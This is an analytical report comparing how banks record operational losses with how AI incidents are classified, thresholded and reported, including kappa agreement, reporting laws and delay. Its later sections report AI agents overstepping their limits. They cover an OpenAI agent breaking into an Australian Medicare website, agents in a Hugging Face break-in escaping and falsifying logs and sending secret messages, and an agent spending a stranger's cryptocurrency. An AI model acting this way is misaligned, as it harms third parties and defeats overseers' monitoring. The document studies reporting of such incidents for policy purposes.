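The cyberattack flag only partly solves the problem of classifying cyber losses. Suppose a bank's payment system fails, and engineers find both a faulty update and a burst of suspicious traffic. Under the draft, the bank would have had to choose between external fraud and an IT failure. The flag now lets an analyst add up cyber losses whichever category banks file them under. But the EBA has one flag for technology losses from cyberattacks and another for all other technology losses, so someone still has to decide whether the traffic or the update caused the failure.

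The EBA describes its categories as mutually exclusive, yet it requires a bank to choose the "most relevant" one when an event fits several. That rule is sensible, but two careful banks could easily choose different categories for the same event.

### Correcting for lucky agreement

The consultation showed which rules confused banks, but not how many losses they had misclassified. To measure that, someone has to reclassify a sample of records without seeing the original labels and then compare the two sets of labels. The insurers who labelled test events for ORX and KPMG did something similar, but only for the boundary between operational and insurance risk, so we can learn little from their answers about the seven event types.

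A raw percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of agreement because people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of records on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can be negative.

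Suppose two editors sort 100 AI incidents into accidents and deliberate misuse:

| | Second editor: accident | Second editor: misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First editor: accident | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First editor: misuse | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two editors agree on 80 of the 100 incidents, so p_o is 0.80. Each editor uses "accident" 70% of the time. If they had assigned their labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen "accident" for 49% of incidents (0.7 × 0.7) and "misuse" for 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so p_e is 0.58. Kappa is therefore 0.22 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the editors achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

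The correction matters most for rare categories. If each editor had labelled only five of the 100 incidents as misuse, with just one in common, they would still have agreed on 92. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa would be only 0.16. Readers of a database that reported only "92% agreement" would not learn that its editors rarely agreed on which incidents were misuse.

Real road crash records show the same gap. For *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives using Machine Learning* (2025), experts read written accounts of crashes whose recorded category looked doubtful. Individual experts agreed with the recorded category in 58% to 70% of cases. The two experts who agreed with each other most often did so in 74% of cases, but no kappa in the study was higher than 0.461, so that pair would have agreed on at least 52% of cases by chance alone. The error rate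 in ordinary crash data is probably lower, because the study selected suspicious records.

Kappa should also be reported with an uncertainty interval, because a small sample can produce a high or low value by chance. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of security risks in language model applications with a ranking based on incidents. Prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) ranked first among the experts and twelfth in the incident data. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts and second in the incident data. Weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The two rankings might therefore agree moderately well or no better than chance.

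### People and language models as classifiers

People who classify AI incidents also disagree, though published figures do not always show by how much. Paeth and colleagues report that the team behind CSET's harm framework repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures to make annotators more consistent. Each revision helped, but some variation remained, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal backgrounds. This is a particular problem for intangible harm, since two annotators who agree that a crash broke someone's leg may still disagree about whether an offensive translation harmed anyone. By the time of their paper, annotators had applied CSET's framework to 214 of AIID's more than 750 incidents and the GMF taxonomy to 188, but Paeth and colleagues give no kappa for either.

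Two papers from 2026 give figures, and both compare a language model with people. Mengesha and colleagues used a model to search AIID for incidents that matched a precise question, such as how many self-driving vehicles had caused injury or damage. For each incident, the model marked two conditions as true, false or indeterminate: that the right kind of system or person was involved, and that the right kind of harm had occurred. An incident was a full match only if both were true. Three people then labelled a sample for the question about vehicles, and four people labelled a sample for a question about chatbots and self-harm.

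Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, classified what companies, courts and others did after an incident, such as withdrawing a product or paying compensation. A language model found and saved responses for 6,893 of 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, then gave each of the 6,893 up to five of 32 labels. Two people labelled 300 of these entries without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

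| What they classified | People | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicle incidents (Mengesha and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbot and self-harm incidents (Mengesha and colleagues) | 4 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Responses to incidents (Popchanovska and colleagues) | 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |

In all three comparisons, the model agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, which is encouraging for anyone with thousands of incidents to classify. But agreement with the model was much lower on some individual questions than the averages suggest. On whether a vehicle incident involved the right kind of harm, people agreed with each other at 0.80 and with the model at only 0.51. The model could still do well on full matches because some disagreements about harm don't change whether an incident is included. For example,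 if a person answers "false" and the model answers "indeterminate", both exclude the incident.

Mengesha and colleagues call their test a sanity check because it rests on three to six pairs of people per question and a single run of one model. On the chatbot question, one person's labels agreed perfectly with the model's on full matches. No other pair did, and the researchers suspect that the model's answers may have leaked to that person.

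In the larger study, the two annotators gave exactly the same set of labels to only 81 of the 300 entries (27%). Between them they used an average of 4.7 different labels per entry, and a single difference counted as a mismatch. Kappa was only 0.17 for the label covering protections against conflicts of interest. The data are probably reliable enough to show roughly how often companies investigate their failures, but researchers studying conflicts of interest should reread the entries.

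MIT makes a similar claim for its tracker but gives no number. It describes the language model's agreement with a consensus of human experts as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", and promises an article with the details. The claim is hard to assess without knowing how well the experts agreed, because if their kappa was 0.4, a comparable model would not be much use.

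The comparison may also make the model look more accurate than it is, because a consensus is usually more accurate than one expert. Suppose there are two possible labels, and three experts each label 80% of incidents correctly and make mistakes independently. Any two experts will agree on 68% of incidents, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. The majority label will be right on about 90%. If the model's mistakes are also independent and it matches the majority on 68% of incidents, it is right on about 73%. Its agreement with the majority would be "comparable" to that between two experts, even though it is less accurate than any of them.

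*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes spot-checks of an early version of the tool. They suggested that the model's severity rating might differ from a person's by one or two points for around 20% of incidents. On the tracker's current five-level scale, two points separate the lowest level from the middle one. The developers have since revised the tool, but at the same rate, about 320 of the 1,600 incidents now in the tracker would have a questionable rating. MIT still warns users to treat trends in the data as indicative.

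Consistent errors in severity ratings would skew an average more than random ones, which would partly cancel out. Mylius found that commentary in news reports contributed to misclassifications. The tool therefore has the model first extract the reported harms, then rate their severity without seeing the original articles. This should reduce the influence of dramatic wording, but the model can still make mistakes in the first step that it cannot detect in the second.

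### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

High agreement does not show that the labels are correct. Suppose a bank's clerks used to record a trading loss as internal fraud if they judged that the trader had acted wrongly, and the bank now tells them to do so whenever it has dismissed the trader. Dismissals are on file, so any two clerks will choose the same label and kappa will be 1. But a bank may dismiss a trader who later wins in court, and may keep one who committed fraud. The old rule produced more disagreement, but it tested for the wrongdoing that the category is meant to record.

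Classifiers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same source. Two editors who saw only the "AI-authored" headline about the Nebraska divorce appeal would probably both have recorded the use of AI as established, long before the lawyer admitted it. A language model could well have given the same label from the same headline, but agreement among the three would not have been further evidence that AI was used.

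Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises from the design of their study. Like the classifier, the annotators worked from a list of actions that a language model had extracted from the articles, and did not read the articles themselves. Another language model compared 375 of these extracted statements with their sources and judged 87% of them faithful. In most of the others, the extraction had dropped a hedge or an attribution. If an article reported that a company had "allegedly" suspended a product, but the list omitted "allegedly", both annotators and the classifier would label it a suspension, and their perfect agreement would not reveal the mistake.

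Researchers could test accuracy better by giving classifiers only the first reports of an incident and comparing their labels with the eventual findings. Anthropic's cybersecurity test incidents would be good material, since the company changed its explanation between July and September. Banks could do the same with trading losses that have since gone through the courts. Laycock notes that ORX's members resubmit their full loss history every quarter and may correct old records, so ORX could at least count how often members change an event type. Fully investigated cases are not typical of the rest, but an error rate for them is better than agreement figures alone.

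### Matching the remedy to the failure

Decision trees help most when people misapply the rules, because they make everyone ask the same questions in the same order. ORX added one for tax losses and another for legal costs in 2012. A tree can also settle which category applies when two overlap, though sometimes arbitrarily. In the Basel Committee's tree, the category tied to the earlier question applies. Trees help least when a fact is missing. Clerks who do not know whether a trader meant to break the rules cannot get past the question about intent. An AI incident database that uses a tree should therefore allow "unknown" as an answer at each step and specify where the record goes next.

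For overlapping categories, published rulings on hard cases are usually better. At ORX, a working group considers members' questions and publishes clarifications and examples, which it reviews every year. Once it has decided where benchmark rigging belongs, for instance, no member has to work it out again. The rulings take time to write, and they must be consistent with the rules. Popchanovska and colleagues offer nine worked examples for their taxonomy. Their written rule puts a regulator's fine under legal and regulatory action only, but the first example adds a label for financial remedies, so two annotators could cite the same paper and label a fine differently.

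The instructions given to the annotators and model did not include the nine examples or the rules for separating categories, so the kappa of 0.76 measures how well people agreed without them. Repeating the exercise with the rules included would take little effort and would show how much such guidance helps. If agreement on conflicts of interest stayed near 0.17, the label would probably need to change.

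Allowing multiple labels avoids having to choose between overlapping categories. A scam that uses a cloned voice can be labelled as both fraud and a privacy violation, so a reader interested in either will find it. However, category totals then add up to more than the number of incidents, and annotators have more opportunities to differ. The EBA compromises by requiring one category for counting and every applicable flag for searching. This would suit AI incident databases too, provided that the editors publish rulings on how to choose the main category.

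Extra labels and better rules can't supply a missing fact, but editors can record how sure they are. Mengesha and colleagues told their model to answer "indeterminate" instead of "false" when in doubt, and kept those incidents separate from the full matches. Mylius's tool gives each incident a confidence rating based on whether the reports contain enough information. It also stores a short justification for each decision, so an editor who finds a mistake can often see where the reasoning went wrong.

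Editors should test a model's confidence scores as they would any other label. If they check 100 records that the model rated as 90% certain and find that only 70 are correct, the score is too high and they should adjust it. Records with low scores are the most likely to be wrong, but editors should also check a random sample of those with high scores. A detailed news story can contain an error about the decisive fact, and a model that reads it may assign the wrong label with high confidence. Editors should check the sample against court papers or company reports that the model has not seen.

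## Underreporting, thresholds and delay

An event may be missing from a database because nobody noticed it, because somebody noticed it and kept quiet, because it was too small to report, or because the people who know about it haven't decided yet whether it counts. Banks and AI companies have all four problems.

| Why the event is missing | In a bank | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected | A clerk pays a supplier twice and nobody checks | An agent enters another organisation's server and nobody reads the log |
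| Withheld | A manager hides a loss from head office | The company learns of the intrusion and tells no one |
| Below the threshold | An error costs €4,000 and the threshold is €20,000 | The law covers only incidents that injure people, and nobody was hurt |
| Not yet recognised | Clients are suing, and the bank does not know what it will have to pay | Engineers are still working out what the agent did |

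Missing events leave the same gap in the records whatever the reason, but the remedies differ. Better monitoring finds undetected events but doesn't stop managers from hiding losses. A legal duty to report can reveal hidden events, but not those below the legal threshold. An event can also be missing first for one reason and then for another, as happened in 2026 when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

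### What a threshold removes

For its 2001 survey the Basel Committee asked banks for losses of €10,000 or more, but 13 of the 30 banks sent at least some smaller ones too. With these extra records, and the Basel Committee's breakdown of all the losses by size, one can work out what various thresholds would have removed:

| Threshold | Share of events removed | Share of value removed |
|---|---|---|
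| €10,000 | 59% | 1% |
| €50,000 | 88% | 8% |
| €100,000 | 94% | 12% |
| €1 million | 99% | 27% |

A bank can safely ignore losses under €10,000 if it only wants to know how much money it loses, since this saves more than half the paperwork and misses 1% of the value. But the cutoff would badly mislead a manager who wants to know how often clerks make mistakes, because 7,114 of the 11,494 execution errors were below it. Even the 59% figure is almost certainly too low, because twelve other banks generally used a cutoff of €10,000 or more, so most of their small losses never reached the Committee.

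Different thresholds also make similar banks look different. Suppose two banks have identical losses, distributed as in the survey, but one records every loss and the other records only those of €10,000 or more. The second will appear to have 59% fewer losses, and its average loss will be about €228,000 instead of €95,000. The Committee warned that differing thresholds would distort estimates of both frequency and severity.

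If every record is subject to the same threshold, an analyst can correct for it:

true frequency = observed frequency ÷ (1 − F(u))

Here u is the threshold and F(u) is the share of all losses that fall below it. A bank that recorded 100 losses above €10,000 last year, and believes that 59% of all its losses are smaller than that, would estimate that it had 100 ÷ 0.41, or about 244, losses in total.

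The difficulty is that the bank has no records below the threshold, so it has to assume a distribution F. The losses above the threshold offer some guidance. In the 2001 survey about 11,300 losses exceeded €10,000, 1,747 exceeded €100,000, 284 exceeded €1 million and 39 exceeded €10 million. Each time the amount rises tenfold, the number of losses above it falls to roughly 15%. It seems natural to extend this pattern downwards, but then the answer depends on where the pattern stops:

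| Assumption about losses below €10,000 | F(u) | Estimated true frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Same share as in the 2001 survey | 59% | 244 |
| The pattern continues down to €1,000 and stops | 85% | 667 |
| The pattern continues down to €100 and stops | 98% | 4,444 |

All three assumptions fit the 100 recorded losses equally well, because they differ only below the threshold. A better statistical model would not help the bank choose between them, but the bank could get a rough value of F(u) at little cost by asking a few branches to record every loss for three months.

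A threshold also needs a definition of the amount it applies to. The 2001 instructions did not specify whether the €10,000 was before or after recoveries, and most banks seem to have assumed before. In OSFI's Canadian version of Basel III, the threshold is C$30,000 after recoveries. A bank that sends C$500,000 to the wrong account and gets C$480,000 back can therefore leave the mistake out of its capital data. Leaving it out is reasonable for calculating capital, but it removes the kind of near miss that a payments department could learn from.

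### More than a year from loss to ledger

Even a large loss may take a long time to appear. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) studied over 700,000 losses that 74 large banks had reported to ORX. Each record shows when the event occurred, when staff discovered it, and when the bank recognised the loss in its accounts. On average, banks took 251 days to discover an event and another 184 to recognise the loss, for a total of 435.

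| Event type | Days to discovery | Days from discovery to recognition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | 299 | 149 | 448 |
| External fraud | 117 | 81 | 199 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | 165 | 448 | 613 |
| Clients, products and business practices | 566 | 261 | 827 |
| Damage to physical assets | 60 | 132 | 192 |
| Business disruption and system failures | 77 | 63 | 139 |
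| Execution, delivery and process management | 254 | 143 | 397 |

Some totals differ by a day because of rounding. Physical damage and system failures come to light fastest, because staff notice a flooded branch and customers tend to complain when they cannot withdraw money. Internal fraud takes longer to discover because the people who commit it try to hide it. Failures towards clients take more than two years to reach the accounts, partly because a court or regulator often has to settle them first. Employment disputes surface fairly early but then go on for well over a year.

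Delays also varied by region. Banks in Western Europe took 403 days to discover a loss, compared with 146 in North America, but then recognised it faster (110 days against 150). Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that North American supervisors put more pressure on banks to find losses, while the courts there take longer to resolve them. They also found that banks discovered losses sooner where an index of supervision was higher, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

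These averages are probably too low. A loss enters the ORX data only after it appears in a bank's books, so a fraud from 2010 that nobody had found by the end of the study could not lengthen the average.

The last few quarters of any such series look better than they were because many of their losses are still unknown. Aldasoro and colleagues had some data up to early 2019 but ended their series in 2017 for this reason. A formula like the one for thresholds can also correct for delay. If 60% of losses usually come to light within a year, and a bank so far knows of 90 from last year, it can expect a final count of about 90 ÷ 0.6, or 150. The 60% has to come from older losses, though, so the estimate will be too high if the bank now finds losses sooner.

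The choice of date can change when losses appear to peak. Relative to the banks' income, losses peaked in 2009 by date of discovery and in 2011 by date of recognition. Much of the peak came from bad practices before the financial crisis, and many bankers had sold the products in question several years before 2011, so the recognition dates don't show when conduct was worst.

Banks also learn the full amount of some losses late. ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* (2026) describes significant events whose losses keep growing for years after a bank first reports them. A legal claim first valued at €15,000 might cross ORX's €20,000 threshold in its third year, adding an old event to the record without any new failure.

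### What a bank gains by reporting less

Under Basel III a bank may also save money by leaving losses out. Its capital requirement for operational risk starts from the business indicator component (BIC), an amount based on its income. In the full version of the formula, the bank multiplies this by an internal loss multiplier (ILM):

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8)

LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual losses over the previous ten years, after recoveries. When LC equals BIC, the expression in the brackets is e and the multiplier is one. The multiplier rises and falls with losses, but the exponent and the logarithm dampen the effect, so a bank whose losses double does not have to double its capital.

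Take a bank with a BIC of €1 billion:

| Average annual losses reported | LC | ILM | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €1.5 billion | 1.13 | €1.13 billion |
| €50 million | €0.75 billion | 0.92 | €0.92 billion |
| None | 0 | 0.54 | €0.54 billion |

If the bank actually loses €100 million a year but reports half of it, its capital requirement falls by about €210 million. The bank saves the cost of holding that capital, which is €21 million a year if each euro costs 10 cents to hold.

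Staff would have to hide losses for ten years to achieve this. Hiding one loss of €50 million reduces the ten-year average by €5 million and the requirement by about €18 million, which hardly seems worth the risk of a scandal. Banks are more likely to miss losses because they don't look for them. A manager who puts off buying better fraud detection saves the cost of the software and also keeps the multiplier down.

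OSFI reviews the quality of banks' loss data from time to time. A bank whose data fall short must use a multiplier of at least one, which removes the discount for low losses, and must disclose publicly that it has excluded losses. This does less to deter a bank like the one in the table, whose multiplier would be 1.13 with accurate data. That bank would still benefit from a multiplier of one, unless OSFI required a higher one.

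The European Union has removed the incentive by fixing the multiplier at one. The bank in the table would need €1 billion of capital in the EU whatever losses it reported. But a bank that prevents losses gets no reduction either, because its loss records no longer affect its capital requirement under this formula.

### What accountants can check

Someone who hides a loss from a bank's loss database still has to account for the money in the general ledger, the master record of the bank's accounts. The ledger is kept by different people and for purposes other than tracking losses. An auditor can list its write-offs, compensation payments and legal settlements and look for a matching loss record for each. If the bank paid €300,000 to settle a client's complaint and the database has no record of it, someone has to explain the discrepancy. The Basel III rules in OSFI's guideline require banks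 to have people outside the business units, including internal auditors, check that the loss data are accurate and complete.

Some losses cannot be identified from the ledger. A duplicate payment that nobody has noticed looks like an ordinary expense, a trader can hide a loss among thousands of trades, and customers who leave after a scandal produce no entry. But for losses that a bank knows about and has paid for, the auditor has two records to compare.

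Harm from AI usually leaves no such second record. If Rebecca Green had not read her medical file, probably nobody would have found the false entry. Automated monitoring by companies only partly solves this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, even though engineers were already watching those services.

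The closest AI equivalent to a bank's ledger is the log of what agents have done. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for other cases. A log entry shows that an agent ran a command, but someone still has to judge whether the agent had permission and whether it harmed anybody. Normally only the company can read the log, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face case had faked parts of theirs. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer may have no log to search. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore proposes that reporting cover everyone who supplies or deploys a model, including those who build products on it.

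An event enters a database built from news only if a journalist finds it interesting, and no one has defined how interesting it must be. A bank can roughly estimate how many losses fall below €20,000. The editors of an AI database cannot estimate F(u) for newsworthiness, because the threshold u changes whenever the press becomes more or less concerned about AI. After a famous case, journalists will report incidents they would have ignored a month earlier, and the count will rise even if agents behave as before.

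### Eighty-three days before Australia was told

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of a public product. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

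| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare website | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website was vulnerable | 88 |
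| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

The event went undetected for up to 54 days. For about the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about it but the Australians did not. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is still investigating or is keeping quiet, so this second period could count as either "not yet recognised" or "withheld". OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

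Part of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI wrote to a public address for reporting security flaws, which the agency's staff checked once a day. The message arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. In it, OpenAI described how the model could make the server carry out instructions without a password, and reported no evidence that the model had seen patients' records. The agency confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office about four days later.

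Banks take 77 days on average to discover a system failure and 117 to discover an external fraud, so these delays are not especially long by banking standards. How the intrusion was discovered should worry the editor of an incident database more. Services Australia had not found it by itself, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face case had led the company to search old records. Without that search, the intrusion might never have been found.

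### Nineteen incidents and a hundred warnings

The same search turned up many other cases. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, that OpenAI had also set up a procedure for publishing such cases. Any employee may flag a suspected incident, and staff on the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, particularly if they involve third parties.

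This is sensible, since publishing a flaw before the victim has repaired it would invite more attacks. But it also means that outsiders wait longest to hear about the incidents they most need to know about. OpenAI says it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, which would shorten the wait. The company adopted the procedure voluntarily and can change it.

By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). One agent had bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September. The logs held evidence of both incidents before OpenAI discovered them, because the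 model's written reasoning had raised the question of whether the action was ethical or permitted.

A chart of the 19 incidents by month would peak in early summer. OpenAI's agents may have behaved worst then, as the company has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, which should have reduced such cases. But OpenAI also searched its records from early summer unusually thoroughly, and incidents from September or October may not have surfaced yet. Anyone comparing months would need to know how thoroughly OpenAI had searched each one, and when.

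The page is also probably incomplete. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity. One incident can affect many organisations, and some warnings may concern trivial incidents, so this does not imply that 81 incidents are missing. But most of those organisations have presumably not told the public, so a database that relies on the news will lack their accounts.

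### What the law requires companies to report

None of these cases became public through a legally required report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. Several governments already had reporting laws by then, so the thresholds in those laws are worth examining.

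California's law, SB 53, applies to companies that develop the most advanced models. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of incident that qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
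- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. It is broader than an earlier version of the act, which would have tied reporting to incidents with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that Illinois's SB 315 has the identical definition. An incident outside that definition is therefore not covered by any of the three state laws.

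The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems will have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report any other serious incident, but in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025, which the EU AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026.

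The EU definition has no minimum number of victims, so one wrongful arrest could qualify if it breached fundamental rights law. But it mostly requires that the harm has already happened, so even an alarming near miss falls outside it.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's line

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena had examined the definition in July and found it at least doubtful that OpenAI had to report.

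Three of the four categories were easy to rule out because they require actual harm, and nobody died or was injured. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or over a billion dollars in damage, and the theft of a limited amount of data is far below that threshold.

The fourth category does not require harm, but all of its conditions must hold. First, the model must have deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to conceal anything. The outside investigators' report in late August described secret messages and falsified logs, which made it much easier to argue that this condition was met. Second, the deception must have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test measured the ability to exploit software flaws in a closed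 environment, not deception, so this condition was arguably met.

The remaining requirement is that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet. One could argue that agents able to escape and jointly attack a company might one day attack a hospital or a power grid. But one could also reply that almost every improvement in AI makes some future disaster a little more likely, and that a break-in with modest damage is far less serious than 50 deaths. The official's conclusion was defensible under the wording of the law.

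The wording is harder to defend, because someone has to investigate an incident to know whether it shows increased catastrophic risk, and Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are supposed to supply the information for that judgement. A bank employee who finds a €20,000 payment error reports it because of the amount, without first having to show that it is a sign of a coming collapse.

A threshold this high also makes the data almost useless for estimating risk. If the state receives no reports in a year, the observed frequency is zero, and dividing it by 1 − F(u) to correct for the threshold still gives zero. Officials also cannot tell whether companies had nothing to report or failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

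OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about Hugging Face, according to GovAI. It is unclear whether the company thought it had to.

### Where to draw the line instead

OpenAI has asked California to widen the law to cover behaviour that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases would qualify, because the agents in each got past another organisation's defences and obtained non-public data. The 20 visa applications probably would not, because the form was open to the public. The proposal fits the incidents OpenAI has already had, but it might well miss new kinds of incident.

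GovAI would also make companies report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. But an agency with a small staff could easily overlook a serious report among thousands of minor ones. California's emergency office has said that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In the 2001 banking survey, losses below €10,000 more than doubled the number of records, which gives some idea of the burden.

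Small AI incidents, though, can be more informative than small bank losses. A bank learns little about its next disaster from a thousand payment errors of €50. But an agent that probes the limits of its sandbox and is blocked is doing what the Hugging Face agents did shortly before they found a way out.

Companies could report minor cases as monthly totals and serious ones individually. In 2001, the Basel Committee similarly asked banks for their total losses per quarter as well as a list of events, so that they could include amounts they were unable to break down. Arnold and Llerena would allow companies to combine and anonymise reports, which would make such totals easy to produce. If a company counted 400 blocked escape attempts and two successful ones, officials could calculate the share of events below the threshold from those counts instead of assuming a distribution. The company would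 have to define an attempt the same way every month, and its count would still omit any attempts its monitors missed.

Delay requires a different rule. If a 15-day deadline starting at discovery had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before that. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when quick reporting would interfere with stopping an incident, the company should send a simple notice first and a full report later. Each database record would then need the three dates that Basel III requires of banks, with the date of the first notice in place of the accounting date. Analysts could use these dates to estimate how incomplete the records for the latest months are.

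Companies also need a reason to search for incidents. A company that examines its logs and publishes the results now attracts investigations and bad headlines, while a competitor that never looks can truthfully say it knows of no incidents. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The EU did something comparable for banks when it fixed the multiplier at one. Both approaches have the drawback of softening the consequences for companies that cause harm. A safe harbour could exclude companies that knew of an incident and missed the deadline, but it would have to protect those that found an old incident by searching for it, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach.

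## How pooled databases obtain and check their data

Banks, like AI companies, have reasons to keep their failures quiet. *On the optimal design of operational risk data consortia* (Kiss and Homolya, 2013) cites evidence that when an operational loss becomes public, the bank's market value falls by about as much as the loss if the cause was external, and by more if it was internal fraud. Yet banks have been sending data on their losses to ORX since 2002, including many that newspapers never reported.

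### Data in exchange for data

Only banks that contribute losses can see the pool. Under the rules that Laycock set out in 2012, members have two weeks each quarter to submit their data, starting at least six weeks after the previous quarter ends, and they send their full history every time. A new member that lacks reliable data for part of its business may start by submitting data for the rest, but its income figures must cover the same activities as its losses. Otherwise, a bank that included its American income but not its American losses would look safer than it was.

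Several other rules protect members' identities. A bank reports the country where each loss occurred, but ORX shows the other members only a region large enough that they are unlikely to recognise the bank. New members submit their old losses in special rounds of at least four banks, because if one bank submitted alone, everyone could attribute the newly added losses to it. Banks that leave ORX cannot withdraw their data, partly because the gap would show which losses were theirs.

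The reporting rules make an exception for lawsuits. If clients sue a bank and it sets aside €40 million for the case, the clients' lawyers could use that figure to estimate what the bank expects to pay. A bank that fears a court could make it hand over the record may wait until the case is settled before reporting the provision to ORX, unless it has already disclosed the amount publicly. The exception makes it easier for banks to take part, but some of the largest losses reach the pool years late.

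Large losses are also the hardest to keep anonymous. For any loss of €10 million or more, members must report up to three alleged causes, the jurisdiction, the type of claimant and the bank's own role. Other banks need these details to judge whether a similar loss could happen to them, but the details make it easier to guess which bank lost the money.

### The temptation to hold back a loss

Kiss and Homolya use game theory to explain why banks might report honestly. Their model gives accurate pooled data a value of 1 to each bank. Revealing a large loss costs the bank c, which is less than 1, and unreliable data are worth only k, which is less than c. A bank with a large loss to report then has these payoffs:

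| | The other banks report truthfully | The other banks misreport |
|---|---|---|
| This bank reports truthfully | 1 − c | k − c |
| This bank misreports | 1 | 0 |

Misreporting is better in both columns. If the banks played only once, they would all misreport and the pool would be worthless.

Banks submit data every quarter, though, so they can respond to each other. Suppose every bank reports truthfully until it notices that somebody has misreported, and then stops for good. If costs and benefits stay the same over time, truthful reporting pays as long as:

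p × c < δ^(D + 1)

Here p is the chance that a bank has a large loss in a given period, δ is how much it values a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit now, and D is the number of periods before the others notice. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, a bank that expects immediate detection always reports truthfully. If detection takes ten periods, the bank reports truthfully only if c is below about 0.63. If it takes twenty, c must be below about 0.22.

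Even with fast detection, the banks could all keep reporting untruthfully because none expects the others to be truthful. Kiss and Homolya therefore add a supervisor who checks some of the reports. Even if the supervisor checks every report, permanently expelling banks that misreport does not always deter misreporting. A large enough fine does, even if checks are rare, but Kiss and Homolya know of no consortium that imposes fines.

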